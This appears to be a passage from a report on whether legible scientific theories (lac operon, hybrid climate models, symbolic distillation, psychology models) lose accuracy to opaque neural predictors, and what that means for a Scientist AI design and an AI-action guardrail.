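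A standard example is the lac operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out the core of the mechanism around 1960. When there is no lactose, a protein called the repressor binds to a stretch of DNA called the operator and stops the cell from reading the genes. The repressor occasionally falls off, so the cell always has a few copies of the proteins the genes encode. When lactose becomes available, one of these proteins, permease, lets it into the cell, and another, β-galactosidase, turns some of it into a related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose binds to the repressor and makes it come off the DNA, and the cell then makes far more of both proteins.

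| Part | What it does | Prediction if a mutation disables it |
|---|---|---|
| Repressor | Blocks the genes when there is no lactose | The cell makes the proteins all the time |
| Operator | Gives the repressor a place to bind | The cell makes the proteins all the time |
| Permease | Carries lactose into the cell | Lactose stays outside and the genes stay off |
| β-galactosidase | Digests lactose and makes allolactose | The cell can't digest lactose, and lactose no longer switches the genes on |
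| CAP, an activator protein | Helps the cell to read the genes when glucose is scarce | The cell makes little of the proteins, even with plenty of lactose |

Disabling the repressor has the same effect as disabling the operator, but the mechanism also predicts how to tell the two faults apart. The repressor can drift through the cell, so a working copy of its gene anywhere in the cell restores control. The operator affects only the genes next to it, so an extra copy elsewhere makes no difference. Jacob and Monod confirmed this in bacteria that carried a second copy of the region.

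This account contains no equation, yet it predicts what will happen when somebody changes the system. Cox thought that kind of prediction needed some understanding of the underlying process. Machamer and colleagues argue that it doesn't need a law. They point out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, although the lac operon depends on that step.

### Evolution and biological laws

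The philosopher John Beatty (1995) argues that biology has no laws of its own. In his view, a generalisation about living things either follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes something that evolution happened to produce. The second kind is not a law, because evolution could have produced something else and a law is supposed to be more than contingently true. For example, most strains of *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, have no lac operon. Even Mendel's rule that a parent is equally likely to pass on either of its two copies of a gene depends on how cells divide to make eggs and sperm. That process also evolved, and a few genes break the rule.

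In *Pragmatic laws*, Sandra Mitchell replies that contingency comes in degrees. She thinks the purpose of a law is to help people know what to expect, so a generalisation is more useful when the conditions it depends on are more stable.

Mitchell's standard is more helpful for measuring how much accuracy a legible theory loses, because a contingent generalisation can still be short and accurate. The genetic code is a table of 64 entries that pairs each three-letter sequence of RNA with an amino acid or a stop signal. Beatty would not count it as a law, because it evolved and a few of its entries are different in human mitochondria. But it predicts a protein's amino acid sequence from the RNA copy of its gene almost perfectly. So Beatty's thesis, even if correct, doesn't show that biology lacks compact theories.

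### Short formulas without mechanisms

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that a short formula does not amount to understanding unless somebody knows the mechanism behind it. They reviewed 16 papers on discovering formulas from data. All of them treated shortness as part of interpretability, and only two also considered a formula's physical meaning.

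In one of Rowan and Doostan's examples, a program finds that a force F on the end of a beam bends it by aF − bF². An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam stiffening as it bends further, but only by already knowing about both effects. If the same formula related hours of study to a test score, nobody would know what the two terms stood for. They make a similar point about Kepler's laws, which were short and accurate although Kepler didn't know why the planets followed them. Newton explained why about 70 years later.

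They propose calling a learned model interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a theory that they can derive. The model's length doesn't matter. A large neural network that gives the energy stored in stretched rubber would qualify, because the theory defines what its output means. By the same reasoning, so would the network that Skala uses for one term of density functional theory. That seems too generous, since a chemist knows what the term is for but can't read from the network how it depends on the electrons. They intended the definition for the physical sciences, and it would also be too strict for biology. Biologists' account of how the lac operon works clearly explains something, though nobody derived it from physics.

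Many researchers who search for formulas value shortness in itself. Some argue that a compact formula is easier to connect with existing theories, which scientists also write as formulas. Others value seeing how it will behave outside the data. In the beam example, anyone can work out that the predicted bending starts to decrease once F exceeds a/2b, which is a warning not to trust the formula there. Grundner and colleagues found a fault in their cloud-cover formula in a similar way. Rowan and Doostan reply that no formula's shape guarantees that it will hold in new conditions. They accept that a short formula is easier to derive later from deeper principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws.

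A formula without a mechanism is only partly legible. People can check it for absurd predictions, but they can't use it to work out what would happen if they removed part of the system.

### Knowing the parts but not the amounts

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik described the limits of mechanisms in a 2002 essay, *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* He imagined biologists trying to repair a broken radio with the methods they use on cells. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which ones the radio needed to play. This approach could find a burnt-out part, but it would probably miss one that looked normal but was set to the wrong value. An engineer could find that fault because a circuit diagram gives each component's value, and engineers know how to calculate with those values. Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop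 a similarly precise language.

Without amounts, a mechanism may not even predict whether something will rise or fall. Suppose protein A switches on gene C, but also switches on gene B, whose protein represses C. Adding more A directly triples C's output. If the extra B halves that output, C ends up 1.5 times as active as before. If B instead cuts it to a quarter, C ends up only 0.75 times as active, even though the diagram of parts and arrows is the same.

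The lac operon has this problem too. Permease lets in more of the sugar that switches on the gene for permease, so the system reinforces itself. At intermediate concentrations of a lactose-like chemical, some cells switch fully on while genetically identical neighbours stay off. The mechanism explains why both states can last, but predicting the concentration at which cells switch requires measuring how fast each step happens. Biologists can write an equation for every step, as in the 48-parameter model of growth-hormone signals, but the constants are hard to measure. Alternatively, they can keep the diagram and let a neural network learn the amounts.

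### Neural networks wired like cells

DCell, which Jianzhu Ma and colleagues published in 2018, predicts how well yeast will grow after researchers delete some of its genes. Its layout follows the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that groups genes into small biological processes and those into larger ones. Each process has its own set of artificial neurons. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, a review, explains that such networks have an adjustable connection between two processes if the catalogue lists one as part of the other. All other connections stay at zero.

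DCell is about as accurate as a network without these restrictions, according to another review, *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*. But DeepGO, which used the same catalogue to predict what proteins do, was less successful. Its developers later got better results from a network that ignored the catalogue's structure. The newer system also compared each protein with others whose functions were known, so ignoring the structure may not account for all of the improvement.

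Researchers have since built many networks like DCell, mostly to study cancer. *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model* describes one with 2,086 labelled processes. A user might read a strong response in the units labelled "DNA repair" as evidence that a drug works by damaging DNA.

That reading may be wrong, because the label shows only which genes can influence a unit. Training rewards the network for predicting growth or drug response, so a unit connected to DNA-repair genes can compute anything from them that improves those predictions. Even the sign of its output can be arbitrary, because reversing both that sign and the signs of the unit's outgoing connections leaves every prediction unchanged. Bengio had a similar worry about named variables whose meaning drifts during training.

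In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023), Wolfgang Esser-Skala and Nikolaus Fortelny repeatedly retrained P-NET, a network of this type for prostate cancer, and found that the processes it ranked as important varied between runs. The catalogue's structure also influenced the rankings. A biologist can read the wiring of such a network, but can't treat its labelled units as a discovered mechanism without checks like these.

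### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Biologists can now turn individual genes up or down in large numbers of cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Testing every gene in every kind of cell would take far too many experiments, so several groups have trained deep networks to predict the results.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven networks with very simple alternatives. One test used data from experiments that had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs. The simplest serious alternative predicted each pair's effect by adding the effects of its two genes, measured as changes in the logarithm of gene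 activity.

predicted activity = activity with A turned up + activity with B turned up − normal activity

If a gene's normal activity is 5 on this scale and rises to 6 with A and to 5.5 with B, the prediction for both together is 6.5. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this additive method.

Adding the effects works well because genes rarely interact strongly enough to detect. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a clear departure from the sum in only 5,035 of 124,000 cases, or about 4%. The additive formula can't predict these departures, so a network could have outperformed it there. But none of the networks was better at finding them than a baseline that assumed no gene's activity would change.

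The team also tested predictions for single genes that had not been altered in the training data. No network consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response to altering the genes in the training data. The best method was a linear model that used the effects of altering genes in another cell line. The study covered only four data sets, all from cancer cells, and some of the networks were not designed for these tasks. However, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found a simple method that beat the leading networks, and *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as three established networks on ten data sets.

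The result depends partly on how researchers measure error. Most genes hardly respond to most changes, so a model can score well by describing a normal cell. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a re-analysis of 14 data sets, argues that several common measures do a poor job of separating good predictions from bad ones. It reports that deep networks beat the average and linear baselines on better measures, and sometimes the additive baseline too.

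A larger comparison, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 methods on 25 data sets, with mixed results. For single genes, predicted and measured activity usually correlated above 0.95, but most methods did not reliably identify which genes had changed. The exception was PerturbNet, a deep network whose lists of changed genes overlapped with the real ones by 56% on average. Additive and linear models often still did better on pairs of genes if the training data included at least one gene in the pair. No method predicted consistently well in new cell types.

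*How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) tests a linear method that tries to identify, from a cell's gene activity, which of 1,157 genes an experimenter has turned down. In new cell lines, the method ranked the right gene in its top ten 54% of the time, compared with 43% for ExPert, a deep network. When the training data included cells from the same donor under different conditions, ExPert did better, by 75% to 44%. As with the lotteries, the simpler model did better when the test was less like the training data.

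A linear model may be neither compact nor a mechanism. Sharma and Zelezniak's model for predicting gene activity has 50 weights for each of 2,000 genes, or 100,000 for every cell line. Its arithmetic is easy to follow, and its developers can see which patterns of response different cells share. But unlike the account of the lac operon, the weights don't describe which molecule acts on which.

Even the best of these models predict poorly in new cells. The linear model's predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.47 in four cell lines and 0.25 in two harder ones. At present, a scientist who chooses a legible model for this task loses little or no accuracy, because no opaque predictor does much better.

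That could change, since the outcomes may be more predictable than current accuracy suggests. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.211 for a method that predicts a gene's effects from those of similar genes in the training data. When the researchers used the true answers to choose the similar genes, the correlation rose to 0.592. Nobody could do that in practice, but it suggests that existing measurements contain useful information that current models miss. ExPert's lead on familiar donors also suggests that deep networks could pull ahead as experiments cover more kinds of cell.

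## Combining equations with neural networks

A hybrid model combines explicit equations with a learned neural component. Skala, for example, uses a neural network for one term of density functional theory. In other hybrids, the network learns a solution to a known equation, or only helps people find a better formula. The network's role largely determines how much of the model people can read and how accurate it is.

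### A network inside an equation solver

Google's NeuralGCM, published in *Nature* in 2024, forecasts weather and simulates climate. Like a conventional model, it solves the equations of fluid motion on a coarse global grid, but it uses a neural network in place of the usual closures for clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the grid to resolve.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that combines an equation solver with a neural network. The solver calculates how winds carry heat, moisture and momentum between cells. The network receives the state of one vertical column of air and the sunlight, sea temperature and sea ice there, and returns corrections to that column's rates of change. The same network handles every column on the planet. If the solver calculates that a cell cools by 0.3°C an hour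 and the network adds a warming of 0.1°C an hour, the cell cools by 0.2°C an hour.

Developers of earlier hybrids trained the network separately and then put it into a solver, where small errors could build up until the simulation drifted or crashed. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a differentiable solver so they could train the network inside it. The computer runs a forecast, compares it with ERA5, and uses calculus to work out how each of the network's weights contributed to the error over hundreds of steps. The team began with 6-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them to 5 days. The network therefore learned corrections that still work when each step starts from the output of the last, a condition under which the ocean-eddy formulas had failed.

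In tests on 2020 weather, NeuralGCM and GraphCast made the most accurate forecasts for one to three days ahead. NeuralGCM's ensemble version had lower errors than ECMWF's physical ensemble for almost all variables, up to 15 days ahead. NeuralGCM's forecasts were also less blurred than those of the fully learned models, though more blurred than ECMWF's. In these tests, a hybrid matched the best learned models of 2023, but its competitors have since improved. Google claims that its new AI weather model, WeatherNext 3, makes precipitation forecasts up to 50% more accurate (Gizmodo, 2026).

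For climate simulations, the team supplied observed sea temperatures and started 37 runs. Only 22 stayed stable for 40 years. Each of these runs had smaller long-term temperature errors at about 1.5 km above sea level than any of the 22 physical models in the comparison.

The original NeuralGCM could calculate only the difference between rainfall and evaporation. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) added a network that predicts rainfall, and used conservation of water to calculate evaporation. Suppose winds bring 1 mm of water into a column of air, but the water in the column decreases by 2 mm. Rainfall must then exceed evaporation by 3 mm, so if the network predicts 5 mm of rain, evaporation must be 2 mm.

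This version's average error in long-term rainfall was 0.45 mm a day, compared with 0.74 for physical climate models. The test covered 2002 to 2014, part of the training period, but NeuralGCM also did better against a rainfall record not used in training. Yuval (2026), in *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation*, accepts that the model's 280 km grid is too coarse for operational forecasts. Even so, a pilot programme in India chose NeuralGCM as one of two models for predicting the start of the monsoon.

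If the fluid equations contribute something that a network can't easily learn, NeuralGCM should do better than a fully learned climate model. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) found no general advantage over ACE2, which has no fluid equations and reproduced several regional temperature trends from 1981 to 2014 better than NeuralGCM did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equations, because ACE2 also receives the carbon dioxide concentration and NeuralGCM doesn't.

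*Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) found that both models failed to reproduce a roughly 28-month cycle in which winds high above the equator reverse direction and then change back. The developers had trained both models on forecasts of a few hours or days, which such a slow change hardly affects. Many physical models also have trouble with this cycle, so the equations alone don't guarantee that a model will reproduce it.

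A meteorologist can tell how much of a temperature change came from the winds and how much came from NeuralGCM's network, but not why the network produced that amount. NeuralGCM is therefore more legible than GraphCast but less legible than a conventional model, whose closures are at least written as formulas.

### Equations used as a penalty

A physics-informed neural network learns one solution to a known equation. It takes a position and a time as inputs and returns a quantity such as temperature. Training penalises the network for violating the equation at a set of points.

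training error = misfit to the starting and boundary values + λ × average squared violation of the equation

The number λ sets how much the equation counts. Because the equation is only a penalty, the network can violate it to get a better fit elsewhere.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* that this method can fail on very simple problems, such as the convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at a constant speed β.

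∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

If the pattern starts as sin x, the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The network found this solution when β was small, but its error was close to 100% when β was above 10. In a problem that combined a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93%.

The same network could represent the right solution, so Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the penalty makes it hard to train. In some cases, raising β gradually during training, or training the network on one short period at a time, cut the error by a factor of 10 to 100.

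Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, attribute the failure to overfitting instead. A network can match the starting pattern and then output zero at all later times. Zero satisfies the convection equation exactly, so the network violates the equation only in the short transition to zero, which can fit between the points where the computer checks. Andersen and Matsubara found a large violation between those points even though the training error was small. When they added a penalty on how sharply the violation changes around each point, the network learned the correct solution.

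The check between training points is direct evidence of overfitting for the convection and wave equations. Andersen and Matsubara accept that training difficulties explain the errors on some other equations, where the solutions violated the equation as much at the training points as between them.

Even without these failures, a conventional solver is usually a better choice. The review *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026) concludes that conventional solvers are more accurate on routine problems and need much less computation. The 2019 paper by Maziar Raissi and colleagues that popularised the method did not compare it with a well-tuned conventional solver, according to *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026). Raissi also co-authored *NewPINNs* (Chandran, Makki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer method that uses a conventional solver for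 the physics. The network outputs a state, the solver advances it, and training reduces the difference between the solver's result and the network's prediction.

Physics-informed networks are more useful when part of the equation is unknown. For example, an engineer might know the equation for heat flow but not how well a particular material conducts heat. The network can estimate that number from temperature readings, giving a readable constant in a readable equation. When the whole equation is known, the method is another way of computing what an existing theory implies, rather than a source of new theory. The inference machine in the Scientist AI design has the same job.

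### Extracting a formula from a trained network

Symbolic distillation tries to replace a neural network with a formula. Miles Cranmer and colleagues described the method in 2020 for systems of interacting bodies, such as planets.

In one method, researchers first train a neural network made of two smaller ones. The first takes the properties of a pair of bodies and returns a few numbers, called a message. The computer adds up the messages for each body, and the second network turns the total into a prediction. Training also favours messages in which as few numbers as possible carry information. A symbolic regression program then looks for a formula that approximates each small network. Finally, the researchers combine the formulas and refit their constants to the original data.

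Searching for the two formulas separately takes much less work. If each has a million candidates, there are a trillion possible pairs, but a program that searches for one formula at a time has to consider only two million candidates.

Cranmer and colleagues applied the method to a simulation of dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. They used the masses and positions of each halo's neighbours to predict how far the density at that halo exceeds the average. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* reports that the resulting formula fitted the simulation better than an existing formula designed by hand. They also repeated the process without the densest 20% of halos, then compared the new formula with the network it came from.

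| | Average error on the halos used for training | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the training halos but 37% lower on the densest ones. The first comparison may favour the network, because a flexible model can fit chance details of its training data. The second is stronger evidence because neither model had been fitted to such dense halos, but it comes from a single simulation.

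Pablo Lemos and colleagues used the same approach to recover the law of gravitation from 30 years of solar system data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. According to Quanta Magazine, their formula predicted the motions of planets and moons far better than the network did. Vafa and colleagues found no such law in a network without Newton's laws built in. Distillation can find a short law only if the network has learned something close to one and its structure lets researchers break the problem into parts.

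### Using a network to find what a theory lacks

Researchers can also use a network to improve a readable theory and then make predictions with the theory alone. Liang describes a study, done with Drew Fudenberg, of how people play simple games. The best readable model assumed that each player expects the opponent to choose at random and so picks the action with the highest average payoff. A machine-learning model predicted better, so Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games where it was right and the readable model was wrong.

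In those games, players were avoiding risk. Suppose one action pays $10 or nothing, depending on the opponent's choice, and another always pays $4. The readable model predicts the first action because its average payoff is $5, but many people prefer the certain $4. Once Fudenberg and Liang added risk aversion, the readable model predicted as well as the machine-learning one. In another case that Liang describes, a model of repeated play was only about 30% complete. Researchers found that players sorted their actions into two groups and avoided repeating actions from the same group. With this added, the model predicted as well as the best machine-learning method.

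In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths turned this approach into a general method they called scientific regret minimization. They compare the theory with a network's predictions instead of the raw data, because individual responses are noisy. Suppose a theory predicts that 50% of people will choose option A, and four of the five people in the data choose it. The difference could easily be due to chance. If a network trained on millions of similar choices predicts 52%, there is little reason to change the theory, but if it predicts 79%, the theory is probably missing something.

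Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine, a website where people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Their first readable model added up a value for each person in danger. The network helped them find principles this model was missing, such as how much the age or sex of the two groups matters. In separate tests, they confirmed three of the effects they had discovered.

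The method normally needs a huge data set for each kind of experiment. Marcel Binz and colleagues designed Centaur, which they introduced in *Nature* in 2025, to avoid this. They built it by further training Llama, a language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to study an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of different reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people were choosing the product with more positive ratings and using the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The criterion measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better.

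In the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score fell to 71.7. The readable model now fitted about as well as Centaur. However, the researchers had revised it after studying errors in the same experiment, so its performance in a new experiment would be a better test.

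Many psychologists doubt that Centaur is a good model of human thought. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur often didn't answer "J" and continued to predict the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied on other patterns in the text.

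These faults matter less if researchers use Centaur only as a guide, because they can test the resulting theory on human choices. The faults could still mislead researchers, though. If Centaur predicts a choice from a quirk in how the experiment was recorded, the gap between its accuracy and the theory's doesn't mean that the theory lacks a psychological principle.

### Reading a trained network

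Some researchers try to interpret a scientific network directly. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from many kinds of organism. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. To study it, the team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent Evo 2's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large set.

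Some features in Evo 2 became active at the boundaries of the protein-coding parts of genes, and one became active on viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, though nobody had labelled these regions for the model. The team identified the features mainly by comparing them with existing maps of genomes, so the evidence shows that Evo 2 had learned concepts biologists already knew. Those maps rest partly on earlier experiments, but the comparison doesn't test a new biological claim.

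BPNet, an older and much smaller network that Žiga Avsec and colleagues published in 2021, predicts where certain proteins bind to DNA in mouse stem cells. By studying its predictions, the team found that some proteins help others bind nearby but do not get the same help in return. They confirmed this one-way effect by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change individual binding sites in real cells.

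BPNet's predictions led to a legible statement about how the proteins interact, but unlike BPNet, the statement doesn't predict binding across the genome. Similarly, a list of Evo 2's features shows some of the information the model uses, but not how the model combines that information into a prediction.

### When the network absorbs the physics

A hybrid can predict accurately even when its readable part is wrong, because the network can learn to correct the error. Suppose the force from a spring stretched by x is 2x + 0.1x³. A physicist builds a hybrid that predicts the force as kx + n(x), where k is the spring's stiffness and n is a neural network. If k is 2, the network can learn 0.1x³. Even if k is −5, it can learn 7x + 0.1x³. Both versions make the same predictions, so the physicist can't determine the stiffness from how well the hybrid fits the data.

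In 2021, Yuan Yin and colleagues proposed one remedy, a method called APHYNITY that looks for the smallest network correction that still fits the data. This rules out a stiffness of −5, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. The average squared correction is smallest at k = 2.06 if the measurements are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and at k = 2.54 if they are spread evenly between −3 and 3. The estimated stiffness changes with the range of the measurements because a straight line can approximate part of the cubic term.

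The physicist could instead measure the stiffness separately, using very small stretches, and keep it fixed while training the network. Another option is to limit what the network can represent. Liang describes a hybrid by Peterson and colleagues that keeps the structure of prospect theory.

value of a lottery = Σ u(prize) × π(probability)

Neural networks learn the function u, which gives the value of a prize, and the function π, which gives the weight people put on a probability. Both functions are legible because each depends on a single number. Anyone can plot them and see, for example, whether people overweight small probabilities. Their extra flexibility made the hybrid better at predicting choices than prospect theory with the usual formulas for u and π. The hybrid was also slightly more accurate than a version that left out probability weighting.

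NeuralGCM's design also limits its network, which can change conditions within a column of air but can't move air between columns. The network could still learn the wrong cause. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested this by raising sea temperatures everywhere by 2°C or 4°C. Global rainfall in NeuralGCM increased by about 4.1% per degree, fairly close to the 3.4% in physical models. But with 4°C of sea warming, the air near the surface warmed by only 0.75°C per degree, compared with 1.05°C in the physical models.

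NeuralGCM did worse higher up, where it cooled the air too much around the top of the tropical troposphere and the bottom of the stratosphere. In recent decades the lower stratosphere has cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide has increased and ozone has declined, while the seas have warmed. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input. Chen and colleagues think its network probably learned from ERA5 that warmer seas go with a cooler stratosphere, and reproduced that correlation when only the seas had changed.

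The fluid equations in NeuralGCM don't reveal this mistake. A test on past weather wouldn't either, because the two changes happened together in that data. Chen and colleagues also suggest checking for errors in the model's storms by running it with the network selectively switched off. Researchers could then compare the result with known solutions and with other solvers to find out whether the error comes from the equations or the network.

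## Where a scientist AI needs legible theories, and whether they make it uncompetitive

A Scientist AI could combine readable theories with opaque networks, much as NeuralGCM does, which bears on the argument that legible theories would make it uncompetitive. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many valuable domains have no compact laws, so the best legible theories there predict less accurately than opaque predictors.
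2. A legible system has to do without opaque predictors.
3. Users choose the most accurate system.
4. A legible system will therefore lose to its opaque competitors.

The first premise is true of some domains. Nobody has a readable theory that predicts the structures of large proteins or next week's weather as well as a neural network does. But short formulas seem to lose little accuracy for ordinary copper or a small series of related drugs, and simple linear models often match the networks that predict the effects of altering genes. Where networks are more accurate, a short theory that nobody has found yet can't help a user who needs a prediction this year, so the argument needs only the gap in accuracy.

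### Opaque predictors as tools

The second premise doesn't hold for the Scientist AI. Its inference machine is already an opaque network, and the original proposal allows a learned predictor to serve as the theory when nothing shorter works. Bengio and colleagues also describe a "scaffold" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which is ordinary code that queries the Predictor and may call other tools. AlphaFold could be one of those tools.

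The paper's rules for labelling data suggest how the system could treat a tool's output. The system records "this article claims X" as a fact about the article and treats X as a hypothesis. It also records the result of running a program as a fact. So "the toxicity program flagged this compound" could count as a fact, while "this compound is toxic" would remain a hypothesis with a probability.

Suppose 20% of a company's compounds are toxic, and the program flags 90% of the toxic ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 compounds, it flags 180 toxic and 80 harmless ones, so a flagged compound has a 69% chance of being toxic. In an unfamiliar chemical family, the program might flag 60% of toxic compounds and 40% of harmless ones, so a flagged compound would have only a 27% chance of being toxic. A system with the program's record in each family can rely on its flags in the first case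 and mostly ignore them in the second. A chemist could read and question that record, even though nobody can read the program's reasons.

Competitors can call the same tools as a Scientist AI, so tools can at best help it match them. The systems would then compete on work that no narrow tool does, such as choosing which hypothesis to test next or interpreting a surprising result.

### What users choose on

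Users care about more than accuracy. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. He also cites Andrew Forde, head of AI research at KPMG Canada, who says that opacity has held back companies' adoption of widely used models. But Forde adds that people use these systems even while they distrust them. ECMWF's case suggests that accuracy can be enough, since it began issuing forecasts from an opaque network without waiting for anyone to explain them. This evidence doesn't show how many users would accept a less accurate system to get a readable one.

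LawZero may avoid direct competition at first. According to Patriquin, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail for existing models, and it hasn't decided what its eventual product will be. A guardrail estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. A company would use it alongside its main AI, so the guardrail wouldn't have to outperform that AI at everything.

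The guardrail would still have to be accurate. Suppose one in 10,000 actions is harmful, and a guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones, but also 9,999 harmless ones. Many companies would switch off a guardrail that blocked about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one, however clear its explanations were.

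### Choosing where to be legible

If a Scientist AI can use opaque tools, its designers can ask for readable theories only where they are most useful. Four questions help decide where that is.

| | Protein structure | Storm warning | Drug's safety in humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check each output cheaply? | Partly, with experiments before anyone relies on it | Not in advance, but there are many past forecasts to check | No |
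| Does the use stay within the training range? | Usually, for natural proteins with many known relatives | Usually, except for the most intense storms | Often not, for a new kind of compound |
| Is the question about a new intervention? | Only if someone has altered the protein | No | Yes |
| How costly is an undetected error? | Often a wasted experiment | Possibly many lives | Possibly many lives |

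A reliable test can replace an explanation. If a program proposes a factorisation of a large number, anyone can multiply the factors to check them, so it doesn't matter how the program found them. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that methods which generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on mathematical problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and costly, and gives only part of the answer.

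An opaque model is the better choice for predicting the structure of an ordinary protein, because no readable theory is nearly as accurate and a biologist can compare the prediction with laboratory data before building on it. The model is not enough to explain how a mutation causes disease, because the mutation may hardly change the structure. For that, the biologist needs an account of what the protein does and what it binds to.

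Opaque predictors also suit storm warnings, but for a different reason. Nobody can check tonight's warning before people have to act on it. But forecasters can compare the system's past forecasts with the weather every day, so they know how often a storm follows when it gives a 70% chance of one. That record is less useful for exceptionally intense storms, because there have been so few. Learned models have also tended to underestimate the strongest winds of cyclones. Forecasters therefore have good reason to consult a physical model as well, because it makes different mistakes rather than because people can read it.

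Drug safety is the strongest case for a readable theory. Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including such a case. Researchers who know how a side effect arises can test for it directly. Drugs that block a potassium channel called hERG can disturb the heart's rhythm, so companies test new compounds against that channel before giving them to people.

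Knowing how a drug works doesn't make it safe, since it may also do something nobody has thought of. A readable theory can make people overconfident, as Breiman warned about linear models. An opaque toxicity predictor might catch a danger that the theory misses, so a company should use both and investigate when they disagree.

### When the less accurate method costs less

The cost of testing also affects the choice. Suppose a company wants one compound that passes a laboratory test. Suggestions from an opaque predictor pass 20% of the time, and those from a readable theory pass 10%. If the results are independent, the company needs an average of 1/0.2 = 5 tests with the predictor and 1/0.1 = 10 with the theory.

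Some compounds that pass have a hidden fault, which costs the company $2 million when it appears later. The fault affects 30% of the predictor's successful compounds but only 20% of the theory's, because chemists can use the theory to identify some of the compounds likely to have it.

expected cost = average number of tests × cost per test + chance of a hidden fault × $2 million

The theory needs five more tests but saves 10% of $2 million, or $200,000, so it is the better choice if each test costs less than $40,000.

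The company could also use the theory to screen the predictor's suggestions before testing them. Suppose the screen doesn't change the share that pass the test. Of every 100 compounds that would have passed, 30 have the hidden fault, and the screen rejects 15 of those along with 10 sound ones. The fault then affects 15 of the remaining 75, or 20%.

| Method | Average number of tests | Cost if a test is $1,000 | Cost if a test is $40,000 | Cost if a test is $100,000 |
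|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque predictor | 5 | $605,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Readable theory | 10 | $410,000 | $800,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Predictor screened by the theory | 5 | $405,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |

The theory is valuable here only because the test misses some faults. If the test caught every fault, the company would do best with the predictor alone, however much a test cost. Combining the predictor with the theory works best in this example because the theory can reveal faults in compounds it would never have suggested. If the predictor's suggestions came from a chemical family that the theory didn't cover, screening them with the theory would achieve little.

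### LawZero's safety case

LawZero released *Safety from Honesty* in July 2026 and wrote in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This claim concerns a different kind of safety from the kind that readable theories provide, so it doesn't answer the argument about competitiveness.

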